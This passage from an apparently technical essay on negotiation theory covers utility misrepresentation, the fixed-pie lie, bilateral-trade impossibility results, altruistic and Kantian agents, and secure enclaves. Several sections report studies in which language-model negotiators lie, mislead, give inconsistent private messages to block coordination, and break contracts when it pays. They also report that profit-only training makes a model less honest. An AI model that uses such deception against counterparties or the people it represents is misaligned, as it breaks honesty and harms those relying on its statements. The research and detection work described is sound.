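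The result depends on the rule that nobody may claim to enjoy risk, and Gómez sees no reason why a liar should obey it. Without the rule, neither party has a dominant strategy. In the example, the cautious party's share can end up anywhere between a quarter and a half, and a party that can commit to its claim first can choose the outcome it prefers within that range.

With several goods, the parties can also lie about which goods they prefer. Kıbrıs (2002), in *Misrepresentation of Utilities in Bargaining*, notes that this leaves no dominant strategy even for cautious claims. Sobel (1981), in *Distortion of Utilities and the Bargaining Problem*, considered the division that would result if both parties had equal budgets and bought the goods according to their true preferences, at prices that balance supply and demand. He proved that this division is also an equilibrium of the lying game,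 meaning that some pair of reports produces it and neither party can then do better by changing its report. The theorem covers both the Nash and the Kalai–Smorodinsky rules. It does not guarantee that the parties will find this equilibrium, and Kıbrıs warns that the outcome after lying may not even be Pareto-optimal.

An honest party has some protection against these lies about utility. The Nash rule gives each side at least half of the most it could have got, measured by its own report, if the goods are divisible, the reported utilities are cautious or neutral, and both walk-away values are known to be 0. A truthful A therefore gets at least half of its best result, whatever B says about its utilities. A has no such guarantee if B lies about its walk-away value. When B falsely claimed a walk-away value of 40, A got 30 out of a possible 95.

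### Feigned opposition

In the earlier delivery example, both companies prefer the same date. If B discovers this first, it can pretend to want the 15th and ask for a better price in return for giving it up, so A pays for a date that B wanted anyway.

Gratch, Nazari and Johnson (2016), in *The Misrepresentation Game*, generalise this trick. Their liar looks for the false preferences that would gain it the most while the deal still looks fair and efficient to the other side. In a common class of negotiations, the best lie is to claim exactly the same priorities as the other party. They call this the fixed-pie lie because it makes the negotiation look like a struggle over a fixed amount. People readily believe it because they tend to assume from the start that the other side's interests oppose their own.

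Suppose a man and a woman are dividing three apples and three oranges. Every piece of fruit is worth $5 to him, but she values apples at $10 and oranges at nothing. If both are honest, she can take two apples and he can take the rest, which gives each of them $20 worth of fruit. If she says that she likes all fruit equally, she can propose to take the three apples and leave him the oranges. He thinks they each get $15 worth, but she gets $30 worth. The total rises from $40 to $45, so the lie produces a better deal than honesty if deals are judged by their total value.

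Gratch and colleagues checked all 14,400 combinations of two parties' rankings over five issues. Lying never left the liar worse off than honesty would have, as long as the other party believed the lie. When the parties could divide every issue freely, the deceived party always got exactly half of what it could have had.

They also tested the lie on 75 people recruited online. Participants read a conversation in which another party discussed how to divide a basket of fruit and then made an offer. The offer was the same for everyone, but the other party's stated preferences differed.

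| What the other party said | Accepted the offer | Fairness (out of 5) | Trust (out of 5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| It had the same priorities (false) | 88% | 3.73 | 3.15 |
| Its true priorities | 58% | 2.81 | 3.04 |
| Nothing about its priorities | 56% | 3.04 | 3.19 |

The victims judged the deal fairer than people who heard the truth did, and they trusted the liar no less. This suggests that people judge an offer by what the other side seems to get from it. An agent that computes fairness from a table of both sides' gains can be misled in the same way, because the liar supplies half of the table. The results do not show that honest negotiators do worse in general, because the honest party in this experiment openly kept most of the gain for itself.

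Parties that meet repeatedly can also lie about favours. Mell, Lucas and Gratch (2015), in *An Effective Conversation Tactic for Creating Value over Repeated Negotiations*, describe how one side can accept a deal that suits it, call it a sacrifice and ask for repayment next time. In their experiments, agents that asked for favours led people to find more joint gains in later rounds, whether or not the agents repaid the favours. But people withheld those gains from agents that broke their promises, so the agents that repaid earned the most.

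### What language-model agents do

Language models can use these tactics without being programmed to. Zhu, Cui and colleagues (2026), in *PieArena*, had models negotiate over cases adapted from business-school courses and measured how often they lied. The rate was about 40% for Gemini 3 Pro, 34% for GPT-5.2 and 32% for Claude Sonnet 4.5, while rates for xAI's models were in the single digits or low double digits. These rates depend heavily on the setting and on what counts as a lie. *Evolving Deception* (2026) reports deception rates above 84% in bidding scenarios, even when the instructions did not mention deception. Explicit permission to deceive made GPT-5 fabricate more but did not improve win rates.

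*Used Car Salesbots?* (Miceli-Barone, Belle and Cohen, 2026) examined what form this dishonesty takes. Two copies of the same model bargained over the price of a grocery item. In some trials, one side was told both price limits and the other was told only a range for its opponent's. Another model scored the informed side's honesty from 0 to 4, where 0 is an outright lie, 1 is misleading but technically true, and 2 is withholding information. All five models averaged between 1.0 and 1.3. Outright lies also occurred, as when a Claude Opus 4.7 seller named a minimum price about $1 above its real one. A second judging model classed more statements as outright lies, so the exact scores are less reliable than the general pattern.

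The informed side gained nothing from this. It got only 28% to 42% of the available surplus, although standard theory predicts it should get most of it. The uninformed side often opened with a price beyond its opponent's real limit because it did not know the limit, and this worked like a tough opening position. The informed side opened more softly and conceded more. The researchers also compared the models' honesty with their average profits and found almost no difference in profit, but that comparison is weak evidence about whether lying helps, because a model that plays both roles against itself and nearly always reaches a deal will average about half the surplus however much it lies.

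Miceli-Barone and colleagues trained a small open model, Qwen3-8B, rewarding it only for its own gain, not for deception. Sellers trained this way moved the price in their favour by 35% to 47% of the surplus, depending on the training method, and became markedly less honest. In one version, the average price exceeded the untrained buyer's limit, so the buyer lost money by trading. When the researchers trained one model to play both roles against itself, it closed fewer deals and total gains fell. A designer who trains an agent on its principal's profit should therefore plan to measure its honesty separately.

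Language models can also be poor at protecting themselves. In the price negotiations, the uninformed side tended to trust claims it could not verify. *Who Should Know What?* (November 2026) includes a conversation between a GPT-5.1 buyer and a Claude Sonnet 5 seller whose outcome depends on a false claim about cost. Sonnet also tried to accept offers that would have lost it money, even though it knew its own cost or value. It did so 8 times in 90 negotiations with the least information about the other side and 5 times in 90 with coarse information, but never with full information. Safeguards in the experiment blocked all 13 attempts.

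Private channels also let an agent deceive others by telling them different things. In *SCARCE* (Kumar, Abebe and colleagues, 2026), five coding agents bid for time on a shared machine for running their programs and could message each other privately. In fewer than 1% of rounds with one model, GLM-5.2, an agent gave two others inconsistent information, either by making something up or by leaving something out, to stop them from coordinating or to get its preferred order. The researchers did not see this with the other seven models. An agent deceived this way could hardly detect it from its own conversation alone.

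Agents more often used a milder tactic, making unverifiable claims to win credibility. Such claims appeared in 8% of rounds with Claude Opus 5 and 15% with gpt-oss-120b. For example, an agent that was about to lose its place anyway might describe the loss as a concession, much like the false favours in repeated deals.

### Checking the answers

A can check B's statements against its offers. If B says that delivery matters most but gives way on delivery first, either the statement or A's reading of the offers is wrong. Gratch and colleagues regard such discrepancies as a good sign of deception, but a careful liar can bargain as if the lie were true. The check is weakest for walk-away values. B would contradict its claim of 40 only by accepting P, which is worth 30 to it, and it has no reason to accept P while S is still possible. A could insist on P until the deadline, but if the other customer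 is real, A ends up with nothing.

Asking for trade-offs works better than asking about needs, because B can call every term very important but can't say that every term matters more than every other. Jonker and Robu (2004), in *Automated Multi-Attribute Negotiation with Efficient Use of Incomplete Preference Information*, enforce this limit by scaling each party's declared weights to add up to 1. In their example of a car sale, the buyer gives a tow bar a raw importance of 90 out of 510, or 18% of the total, and price 300, or 59%. If the buyer doubles every number, the shares stay the same. If it doubles only the tow bar's number, the tow bar's share rises to 30% but the share for price falls to 50%, so the seller has less reason to concede on price.

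A can also test a stated trade-off by making a counter-offer that B should find just as good if the statement is true. The man in the fruit example could propose to take the apples himself and leave the oranges. The woman's statement implies that this deal is worth the same $15 to her, but it is actually worth nothing to her. She has to accept it, take back what she said or find another excuse.

These tests miss other lies. The fixed-pie lie passes the scaling test because it changes the order of the weights but not their total. Comparing contracts with each other doesn't show how B values them against no deal, so a false walk-away value passes both tests. Jonker and Robu report that 74 students, negotiating with software agents and with each other, had so far found no obvious way to exploit their method in a single negotiation, but they did not prove that honesty is the best strategy under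 it.

#### Revealing a little at a time

A can limit its own exposure by revealing only part of its preferences. Jonker and Robu let each party declare the weights of some issues and keep the others private. For each issue, an agent computes

δ = (W_other − W_own) / (W_other + W_own)

where W_other and W_own are the two parties' weights for that issue. It then multiplies its usual rate of concession by 1 + δ, so it gives way faster where the other side cares more. In the car example, the tow bar has a weight of 0.176 for the buyer and 0.029 for the seller, which makes δ equal to 0.71. The seller's rate of concession rises from 0.30 to 0.51, and its second offer includes a fairly good tow bar where the first had none.

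The agent estimates the undisclosed weights from the other side's offers. When the buyer disclosed only its weight for the tow bar, and both parties gave price the same weight, the seller estimated the buyer's weight for air conditioning at 0.141, while the true figure was 0.176. They agreed in the fifth round on a deal very close to Pareto-optimal.

Across 96 such negotiations, sharing weights and estimating the rest improved results by around 10% when the parties' priorities were opposite and by 3% to 4% when they were partly different. It didn't improve them when the priorities were the same, since there was nothing to trade. An agent usually can't tell in advance which case it is in, so it makes sense to disclose one weight first and see whether the answer suggests a possible trade.

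The order of disclosure also matters, because the fixed-pie lie requires the liar to know the other side's priorities. If A speaks first, B can claim to share each priority A states. If B has to answer first, it must lie without knowing what A wants, and may commit itself to a false statement that works against it. In a simulation by Gratch and colleagues, the fixed-pie lie earned the most once the liar had learned the other side's whole ranking, while honesty did best at some points before that. B can still be evasive when it answers first, for example by answering a question about price and delivery with a true but useless remark about packaging.

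A can also wait to ask until the answer no longer gives either side a bargaining advantage. A buyer with an urgent deadline hides it while the price is being negotiated, but can safely mention it once the price is fixed. *LLM Information Fiduciaries Improve Negotiation Outcomes* cites a procurement experiment in which suppliers knew which location the buyer preferred. Before the auction, 42% of bidders recommended that location, but 94% of the winners did so afterwards. The intermediary in the domain-name experiment used the same timing, and 87% of pairs adopted its proposal, which usually added new terms and left the price unchanged. Waiting does not undo the effect of a lie that has already shaped the first agreement. If B won S with an invented rival offer, it can refuse any later proposal that would give it less than 80.

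## Rules that make honest answers worthwhile, and their limits

All these checks leave B with a reason to lie if it expects to pass them. A designer who also controls the negotiation's rules can try to remove that reason. Economists call rules incentive-compatible if telling the truth is each party's best choice when the others do so, and they call the study of such rules mechanism design.

A familiar example is the sealed-bid auction in which the highest bidder wins but pays only the second-highest bid. A bid determines whether the bidder wins, but not the price it pays. A bidder who values the item at 70 should therefore bid 70. A lower bid might lose the item when the bidder could have won it for less than 70, and a higher bid might win it for more than 70.

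Agents don't always answer honestly under such rules, even though honesty is best for them. Albayaydh and Zhao (2026), in *Do LLM Agents Negotiate Rationally?*, ran an auction of this kind 30 times with each of two language models. One model bid its exact value every time. The other did so in only 3.3% of trials, although its bids were close and the item always went to the right bidder. *Do Matching Mechanisms Work with LLM Agents?* (2026) recommends stricter guarantees of honesty for markets of language-model agents than for conventional ones. It also suggests that its descriptions of the rules may have been too complex for some agents to reason about, which could have kept them from recognizing that honesty was in their interest.

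The auction works because rival bids set the price. With one buyer and one supplier, there are no rival bids, and both sides have information to hide.

### The Myerson–Satterthwaite theorem

Suppose A wants to buy a single machine from B. The machine is worth v to A and c to B, so both can gain whenever v is above c. Only A knows v and only B knows c. The values are independent, and each can fall anywhere in a range that both parties know. The ranges overlap, so neither party can be sure a worthwhile deal exists. Both parties value every euro equally and neither minds risk.

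Myerson and Satterthwaite (1983), in *Efficient Mechanisms for Bilateral Trading*, proved that no rules can then meet these three requirements together:

- Participation is voluntary. Each party, knowing its own value, expects to do at least as well as by walking away.
- There is no outside money. B receives exactly what A pays.
- Trade is efficient. It takes place whenever v is above c and never when v is below c.

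The theorem covers haggling, sealed offers, mediators and any other procedure, by an argument called the revelation principle. Whatever strategies the parties settle on in a negotiation, a coordinator could instead ask each party for its value in confidence, work out what that party would have done, and do it on the party's behalf. B cannot gain by lying to the coordinator, because then it could also have gained by acting differently in the original negotiation, and its strategy there would not have been its best. Any result that a negotiation can reach can therefore also be reached by a rule under which both parties report honestly, so the proof only has to show that no such rule works.

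Segal-Halevi and Hassidim (2018), in *Truthful Bilateral Trade is Impossible even with Fixed Prices*, give the intuition. To keep A honest, the rule can charge A the lowest value it could have reported and still got the machine, which is c. To keep B honest, it can pay B the highest cost B could have reported and still made the sale, which is v. If v is 0.8 and c is 0.3, A pays 0.3 and B receives 0.8. Each party gains 0.5, which is the whole gain from the trade, so somebody has to add another 0.5.

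More elaborate payments don't remove the shortfall. Suppose v and c are each equally likely to take any value from 0 to 1. The possible gains then average 1/6, counting cases without a worthwhile deal as zero. Myerson and Satterthwaite show that the smallest subsidy that would make trade both voluntary and efficient is also 1/6. If a platform wants to earn money from the negotiation, even more of the gains are lost. In the same example, the most profitable rule for a broker allows a trade only if v exceeds c by at least 1/2, which loses half of the possible gains.

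The theorem doesn't apply to some negotiations because the ranges of the two sides' possible limits don't overlap. In the price negotiations by Miceli-Barone and colleagues, a seller of rice had a minimum price between $1.20 and $2.10, and the buyer had a maximum between $2.10 and $3.00. Every such pair could have accepted a fixed price of $2.10 without either side revealing its limit. The high deal rates in that experiment, at least 97.5% for every model, are therefore no evidence against the theorem.

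*The Gains from Trade Under Fixed Price Mechanisms* (McAfee, 2007) lists other exceptions. In a market with many buyers and sellers, the loss per trader shrinks towards zero. If v and c are correlated, one party's report helps check the other's, and efficient trade may become possible. Efficient trade may also be possible when the parties can trade any quantity instead of a single item.

### Splitting the difference

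How much two self-interested parties must lose depends on which values are likely. In the example with values from 0 to 1, a simple rule does as well as any. A names a bid and B names an ask at the same time. If the bid is at least as high as the ask, they trade at the midpoint, and otherwise they don't trade.

The rule does not make honesty pay. A lower bid brings A a lower price whenever the deal still goes through, so A bids below its value unless that value is already low, and B has the opposite incentive. Chatterjee and Samuelson found an equilibrium in which both follow straight-line formulas:

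A's bid = (2/3)v + 1/12

B's ask = (2/3)c + 1/4

If the machine is worth 0.70 to A and costs B 0.50, A bids 0.55 and B asks 0.583, so they don't trade, although any price between 0.50 and 0.70 would have benefited both. Under these formulas, they trade only if v exceeds c by at least 1/4. The realised gains still average 9/64, about 84% of the possible 1/6, because the lost deals are the ones with small gains. Myerson and Satterthwaite proved that no voluntary rule without outside money can do better in this example.

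A fixed price of 0.5, which each party can only accept or refuse, realises gains of 1/8, or 75% of what is possible. The parties don't have to calculate anything and have no reason to lie. McAfee proved that a fixed price achieves at least half of the possible gains whenever the buyer's median value exceeds the seller's median cost and the price lies between the two. If a designer doubts that the agents will find the equilibrium, a fixed price may be worth losing nine percentage points of the possible gains.

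The doubt is reasonable, because splitting the difference also has bad equilibria. If A always bids 0 and B always asks 1, they almost never trade, and neither can gain by changing only its own behaviour.

Real negotiators can make another offer after one fails. McAfee cites a proof that they can then eventually trade whenever trade is worthwhile, but they lose through delay what they would otherwise have lost through missed deals. A high agreement rate can therefore accompany a large loss. In *When LLM Agents Negotiate*, Liang and Xu (2026) ran 9,840 negotiations over supply contracts in which only the buyer had private information. The language models agreed in 98.9% of cases and captured 95.4% of the possible surplus before counting delay. But they took 2.98 rounds on average, compared with a theoretical benchmark of 1.25, and the delay cost between 21% and 34% of the surplus, depending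 on how patient the parties were. The benchmark already accounts for the buyer's private information, so most of the delay came from how the models negotiated.

### How much it helps if both sides care

Suppose A and B each maximise their own gain plus α times the other's, and both know α. Splitting the difference still has an equilibrium with linear formulas, which we can derive from A's choice of bid.

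Write x for A's bid and m for the lowest ask that B ever makes. Raising x slightly has two effects. It adds deals with suppliers that ask almost exactly x, and it raises the price, by half as much as the bid, in all the deals that A would have made anyway. At the best bid the two effects balance:

(v − x) + α(x − cₓ) = (1 − α)(x − m)/2

Here cₓ is the cost of a supplier that asks x. The left side is the worth of an extra deal to A, including α times B's gain. The right side is the burden of the higher price, which weighs less on a caring buyer because the money goes to B. B's condition is the mirror image, and solving the two together gives

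A's bid = (2/3)v + (1 + 2α)/(12 + 6α)

B's ask = (2/3)c + 1/(4 + 2α)

The bid reaches the ask only if

v − c ≥ (1 − α)/(4 + 2α)

In the earlier example, when α is 0.5, A bids 0.60 and B asks 0.533, so they trade at about 0.567. The table below shows how the required gap shrinks as α rises. Its last column gives the result for a fixed price of 0.5, where a caring party also accepts a small loss if the other is likely to gain more.

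| Concern weight α | Gap needed when splitting the difference | Share of possible gains | Share with a fixed price |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.25 | 84% | 75% |
| 0.25 | 0.17 | 93% | 82% |
| 0.5 | 0.10 | 97% | 86% |
| 0.75 | 0.05 | 99% | 88% |
| 1 | 0 | 100% | 89% |

Moderate concern for the other side recovers most of the gains that self-interest loses, but only full concern recovers all of them. Under a fixed price, even full concern leaves 11% of the possible gains unrealised, because yes-or-no answers reveal too little about the two values.

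The formula for the gap comes from one trading rule, but in this example no other voluntary rule without outside money can do better. Adding α to Myerson and Satterthwaite's proof shows that, under any such rule, completed deals must be worth at least 1/(2 + α) on average. For selfish parties that is 1/2. If every worthwhile deal went through, the average would be 1/3, which is enough only when α is 1. Dropping the smallest deals raises the average with the least loss of value, and the cut-off that just meets the requirement is (1 − α)/(4 + 2α), the same gap as before. These figures hold only when values are evenly spread and α is known. The gaps differ under other distributions, but *Behavioral Mechanism Design* finds that, in general, altruistic agents trade more often than selfish ones under the best available rules.

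For honesty, each party must still receive the whole gain in utility, so a gain of 1 must provide a total utility of 2. Because each party also values the other's money, that gain is worth 1 + α in total, which is enough only when α = 1.

#### Who pays for the concern

A caring agent can sign a deal on which its principal loses money. With α at 0.5, a buyer that values the machine at 0.20 bids 0.267. A supplier with a cost of 0 asks 0.20, so the buyer pays 0.233. A's principal loses 0.033 and B's gains 0.233, which the agent counts as a good result. In this equilibrium, about one deal in nine loses money for one side.

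Companies may not tolerate that. Liang and Xu recommend an automatic profit check for weaker models, which accepted loss-making contracts in 19.2% of their negotiations, compared with 0.6% for mid-tier models and none for the strongest. The same check would block the caring buyer's deal and remove some of the gains in the table. A designer therefore has to decide whether "voluntary" means that the agent is satisfied or that its principal doesn't lose.

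Concern for the other side is also different from giving in quickly. *Training Language Models for Bilateral Trade with Private Information* (Bergemann, Ghili and colleagues, 2026) reports a tournament of 15,000 negotiations among five language models. The most accommodating model got the smallest share of the surplus as a buyer and closed the fewest deals. The model with the largest share and the highest deal rate opened far from its limit and then conceded in measured steps. In the equilibrium above, both parties move their opening figures and each knows that the other will, whereas an agent that accommodates alone can't be sure that the other side will do the same.

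*LLM-Agent Interactions on Markets with Information Asymmetries* (2026) showed a clearer benefit in a market where language-model experts knew more than their customers and could under-treat or overcharge them. Experts with an efficiency-loving objective were never dishonest, customers always came to them, and welfare was optimal at about $6 per person per round. Only the experts had private information, so the result doesn't conflict with the theorem.

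### Altruism and Kantian morality

Altruism isn't the only motive that a designer could give an agent. Rivero Wildemauwe (2023), in *Trade among moral agents with information asymmetries*, compares it with a form of Kantian morality, in which an agent asks how it would fare if the other party behaved as it does. Each agent chooses both a price to ask as a seller and the highest price it would accept as a buyer, before it learns which role it will have. Its utility is

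U = (1 − κ) × (payoff against the other's actual strategy) + κ × (payoff if the other used the agent's own strategy)

where κ, from 0 to 1, is the degree of morality.

Suppose an item costs the seller 0.3 and is worth 0.7 to the buyer, and both agents know this. Each agent asks 0.9 when selling and pays at most 0.1 when buying, so they never trade. A selfish agent can't gain by changing its strategy alone, but a slightly moral agent can. Its current strategy fails the Kantian test, since it would refuse to pay the price it asks. If it switches to asking 0.5 and paying up to 0.5, the two agents still don't trade, because the other asks too much and offers too little. But the agent would now trade with a copy of itself, which adds 0.2κ to its utility. Any κ above 0 makes the switch worthwhile, so the deadlock is no longer an equilibrium.

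An altruist gains nothing from the same switch because it produces no deal. To end the deadlock, the altruist would have to buy at 0.9 or sell at 0.1. In either trade it would lose 0.2 and the other agent would gain 0.6, so it would make one only if its concern weight were above one third.

Rivero Wildemauwe finds the same contrast when one side has private information. If every possible trade is worthwhile, even slight morality (short of κ = 1) leaves only the efficient equilibria, whether the buyer's valuation or the item's quality is hidden. Altruism must be fairly strong to have the same effect. But if sellers may have low-quality items that nobody should trade, κ must be high.

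The results with slight morality require the efficient outcome to already be an equilibrium for selfish agents, because morality only removes the worse equilibria. In the Myerson–Satterthwaite case, where both sides have private information, selfish agents have no efficient equilibrium for slight morality to select. Slight morality may still help with the other problem of splitting the difference, the equilibrium in which A bids 0 and B asks 1. A designer could have an agent check each price it plans to ask against the price it would pay in the other role. That costs little and doesn't require the agent to give money away.

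#### When the contract cannot cover everything

Concern for the other side can also achieve what rules cannot when the difficulty comes after the deal is made. In *Mechanism Design Is Not Enough*, Huang, Tharas and colleagues (2026) consider two firms whose agents carry out a software project together. A contract can forbid an agent from contributing nothing, but it can't enforce high effort if nobody can observe effort. It also has to apply the same rule to situations that its terms can't distinguish, even if the best action differs between them.

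Huang and colleagues prove that in such cases a loss remains under every realistic mechanism, but that agents with enough concern for others can eliminate it. Their agents maximise their own payoff plus λ times the total payoff, which for two parties equals a concern weight of α = λ/(1 + λ). α is 0.5 when λ is 1, and approaches 1 only as λ grows without limit.

The proof assumes that in some situations no efficient action is an equilibrium for selfish agents under the mechanism, and the loss follows almost immediately from that assumption. How often the assumption holds is an empirical question. In Huang and colleagues' simulations of shared resources, prosocial language-model agents did better than selfish ones with every type of contract and every model tested, so concern for others evidently improved outcomes beyond what contracts achieved alone. However, selfish agents can exploit prosocial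 ones if nobody can certify who is prosocial.

### When concern is private too

So far both parties knew α. Usually each party's concern is as private as its costs, and a rule should work without that information.

One known rule keeps reports honest whatever the parties' concern for each other. It goes back to work by Arrow and by d'Aspremont and Gérard-Varet in 1979. Each party's payment depends on the average effect that its report has on the other. In the example with values from 0 to 1, one version has A pay B

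(v² − c²)/2 + 1/3

whether or not they trade, and the machine changes hands whenever the reported v is above the reported c. If A reports a higher value, B has to sell more often, and the extra payment exactly covers B's average cost of doing so. B's expected gain is 1/6 whatever A reports, and A's expected gain doesn't depend on B's report either. A caring agent therefore can't help the other by shading its report, and a spiteful one can't do harm.

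The rule needs no outside money and trade is efficient, so by the theorem it can't be voluntary. A expects to gain v²/2 − 1/6, which is negative if v is below about 0.58, so a buyer who knows that it values the machine at 0.4 would rather stay away. Concern for B makes A more willing to take part, but at α = 0.5 the threshold only falls to 0.41.

Private motives might themselves provide the missing willingness. Bierbrauer and Netzer (2016) studied people who return kindness for kindness. *Efficient incentives with social preferences* (Daske and March, 2024) summarises their finding that rules can be voluntary and efficient if and only if everybody is known to return kindness. The rules include extra answers that nobody chooses. Because a party could have given one of these answers and didn't, its honest answer looks kinder. The construction fails if some parties may be selfish, which is the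 case a designer would most like to cover.

Daske and March allow for selfish and even spiteful parties, whose concern doesn't depend on how others treat them. They add a second set of payments to the trading rule, based on what the parties say about their own concern. In their example, two agents are equally likely to be selfish or to value the other's money at half their own. Each declares which it is and then receives or pays the following number of dollars:

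| | Other declares selfish | Other declares altruistic |
|---|---|---|
| Agent declares selfish | −1 | +2 |
| Agent declares altruistic | −2 | +1 |

A selfish agent expects to gain $0.50 by telling the truth and to lose $0.50 by claiming to be altruistic. An altruistic agent that tells the truth loses $0.50 on average, but the other agent gains $1.50, which the altruistic agent values at $0.75, for a net gain of $0.25. Both types tell the truth and are glad to take part. A third agent collects $2 when both declare themselves selfish and pays $2 when both declare themselves altruistic. It breaks even on average, so it will join for a small fee. If the payments are scaled up enough, the parties' benefit from them outweighs any loss they expect from the trading rule. Daske and March prove that, with at least three agents, some version of this scheme makes efficient trade voluntary in any allocation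 problem.

The device fails for two agents, as Daske and March (2022) prove in a working paper. With no third agent, any money one receives comes from the other. An agent that values the other's euro at less than its own can benefit from such payments only if it expects to receive more than it pays, and the two can't both expect that. A buyer and a supplier would need a third party, perhaps the platform on which they meet.

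Even with three agents, a principal should hesitate to use this scheme. The payments move money towards the agents who care least about others. In the example, the altruistic agent is satisfied, but its principal loses an average of $0.50 per round. Daske and March describe the scheme as a possible money pump, since an outsider could charge fees for it without risk. The scheme also needs payments that can grow as large as necessary.

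There is some evidence of the opposite problem, in which concern for others disrupts rules designed for selfish people. *Robust Mechanism Design and Social Preferences* (Bierbrauer, Ockenfels and colleagues, 2016) shows that some standard rules for trade between two parties fail systematically when the parties have social motives. In an earlier version, Bierbrauer and Ockenfels report laboratory experiments in which a noticeable share of participants did not behave as intended under the best rule for selfish traders. A rule designed for both selfish and socially motivated people did control their behaviour, but it was more profitable only if such departures were frequent. A designer who isn't sure what motivates the agents has to weigh the profit this second rule loses when departures are rare against the risk that they are frequent.

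### The assumption about money

The theorem assumes that an extra euro is worth the same to each party however much it has already paid or received. Garratt and Pycia argue in *Efficient Bilateral Trade* that the impossibility depends on this assumption. They show that two parties with private information can trade efficiently if they are risk-averse enough, if their wealth affects how much they value the item strongly enough, or if their private information has little effect on their utility. They also find that empirically plausible levels of risk aversion are enough in some cases with substantial private information.

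An earlier draft of *Efficient Bilateral Trade* explains how this works. When A and B value the item almost equally, the efficient outcome may be a lottery over who gets it. Efficiency then determines how much money changes hands in each outcome of the lottery but not the odds, so the rule can adjust the odds based on the parties' reports to keep the parties honest. The original impossibility result comes from these near-ties.

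The objection is strongest for individuals who trade something large relative to their wealth, such as a house. For Walmart and a supplier of cheap, frequently bought goods, one more euro is worth about the same whatever the price of a single contract, so the theorem should be a good guide. Garratt and Pycia also use "efficient" in a weaker sense, to mean Pareto-optimal, so an agent that wants the largest sum may still not get it.

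Sometimes the parties can't use money to balance a deal. They may only be able to choose from a list of contracts with fixed prices, like the four contracts P, Q, R and S. Segal-Halevi and Hassidim studied this case under a stricter standard of honesty, in which the truth must be each party's best report whatever the other says. They proved that with M contracts on the list, no such rule can guarantee more than 1/M of the largest possible sum of gains. Picking a contract at random and letting either party refuse it already guarantees that much, so no honest rule can do better in the worst case.

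Rules that make honesty worthwhile are limited because parties can exaggerate their stakes. To guarantee a good share of the total, a rule must favor B when B's stakes are a thousand times larger than A's. A supplier with ordinary stakes could then report enormous ones, unless the rule gives it an equally good result for telling the truth. The rule must do this for both parties on every contract that could matter to them, but the probabilities of choosing each contract can't add up to more than 1. With four contracts, the guarantee is therefore only a quarter of the largest sum. A random pick does much better than that for P, Q, R and S, with an average total of 117.25, or 94% of the largest sum.

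### Proof in place of incentives

The theorem applies only if the values stay private. If the parties could prove that v is 0.7 and c is 0.5, a program could set the price at 0.6, and neither party would have to be paid for honesty. But neither wants to go first, because once B has proved its cost, A can offer 0.51.

Conditional disclosure removes that risk. In *Commitment Games with Conditional Information Disclosure* (2022), DiGiovanni and Clifton study agents that can make their commitments depend on each other's. B's program could reveal B's cost only to a buyer's program that is committed to revealing the buyer's value and then splitting the gain equally. They prove that under certain conditions such agents can reach fully efficient outcomes without a mediator. This requires that the disclosed information be true and that the commitments hold.

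*Evaluating Rational Contracting in Natural Language* (2026) finds that current language-model agents break contracts when they benefit from doing so, and concludes that an economy of such agents will need real institutional incentives for compliance. A verbal promise to use B's cost only for an equal split would therefore give B little reason to reveal it. Albayaydh and Zhao propose software that checks every message against the rules of the negotiation before passing it on. In their tests, this made the outcomes less variable. The software can stop an offer that breaks the rules, but it would let through a false cost in the correct format.

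Secure hardware offers a firmer commitment. *NDAI Agreements* (Stephenson, Miller and colleagues, 2025) considers an inventor who must describe an idea to sell it, but risks the investor using it without paying. Without protection, the inventor's best choice is to reveal nothing. The paper proposes that both sides send agents into a trusted execution environment, a protected part of a computer whose contents outsiders can't read or alter. The inventor's agent reveals the idea there, and the investor's agent examines it and makes an offer. If both accept, the system releases the idea and the payment together; otherwise, it deletes everything.

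Suppose the idea is worth 0.8 with the investor's help and 0.4 without it. The agents divide the extra 0.4 equally, as the Nash product requires, so the investor pays the inventor 0.6 and keeps 0.2. Without the secure environment, the inventor would have had 0.4 and the investor would have had nothing.

The hardware isn't perfectly secure, so Stephenson and colleagues also work out how valuable a secret it can protect. They divide the secret among several providers so that k of them would have to collude to steal it. If each would be caught with probability p and the penalty is C, the secret is safe up to a value of

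Φ = k × C × (1 − (1 − p)^k) / (1 − p)^k

With one provider and an even chance of detection, Φ equals the penalty. With three providers, it is 21 times the penalty if the chances of detection are independent. If an idea is worth more than Φ, the inventor can reveal a part worth no more than Φ. Stephenson and colleagues show that a cap on the investor's budget and a minimum price for the inventor preserve most of the gains even when agents misjudge an idea.

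An agent also has to be able to tell whether it is inside such an environment, because an agent that reveals everything in a fake enclave is worse off than one that doesn't know about the scheme. *Security awareness in LLM agents* (2026) points out that the guarantees hold only if the hardware and the program are as secure as assumed, and studies how language-model agents respond to evidence about that security.

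The more serious limit for ordinary negotiations is that the proposal deals with a secret the other side can inspect. The investor's agent can read the invention and judge whether it works, but it can't check a walk-away value that way, and Stephenson and colleagues assume that both agents know what the inventor could earn alone. Confidentiality alone doesn't prevent lying. The coordinator in Myerson and Satterthwaite's argument already keeps every report secret, and the theorem still holds. A mediator that interviews both sides in private, like the language model in the domain-name experiment, can therefore make people more willing to talk, but it would also need some way to check their answers to avoid the limit the theorem sets.

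B can sometimes supply the evidence. If another customer has offered it a contract worth 40, B may have a signed document. If the terms are too confidential to show A, a program in a secure environment could confirm the signature, use the figure to choose a contract and delete the document. A could then treat any rival offer that B doesn't submit as worth nothing. This would stop a supplier that invents an offer, since a real one would be easy to submit. But A would also lose some deals with honest suppliers whose alternatives are not in writing, such as a customer who usually orders in the spring.

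## Negotiating with a party that may not share the commitment

Supplier B can use a signed document to show that it has another customer, but not that it cares what buyer A gets. A can't tell in advance whether B will look for a deal both can be happy with or take advantage of A's consideration. *Agent Decision-Making in Open Mixed Networks* (Gal, Grosz and colleagues, 2010) examines open systems that include people as well as programs. In its experiments, agents that learned a counterpart's traits, such as helpfulness and trustworthiness, from its behaviour did better than agents that followed the equilibrium strategies of game theory.

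### Three policies in a mixed population

A can care about B regardless of how B behaves (unconditional concern), consider only its own principal (self-interest), or make its concessions depend on B's (reciprocity). To compare these policies using the four contracts, suppose B is either a caring or a stubborn supplier. The caring supplier is happy with Q but will accept P at the deadline if A insists on it, rather than lose the deal. The stubborn supplier demands S to the end.

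| A's policy | With a caring supplier | With a stubborn supplier |
|---|---|---|
| Unconditional concern: propose Q, but sign anything at the deadline | Q (70 for A, 50 for B) | S (30 for A, 80 for B) |
| Self-interest: insist on P | P (95 for A, 30 for B) | No deal (0 for both) |
| Reciprocity: propose Q, and refuse S | Q (70 for A, 50 for B) | No deal, or R (54 for A, 60 for B) if B gives way |

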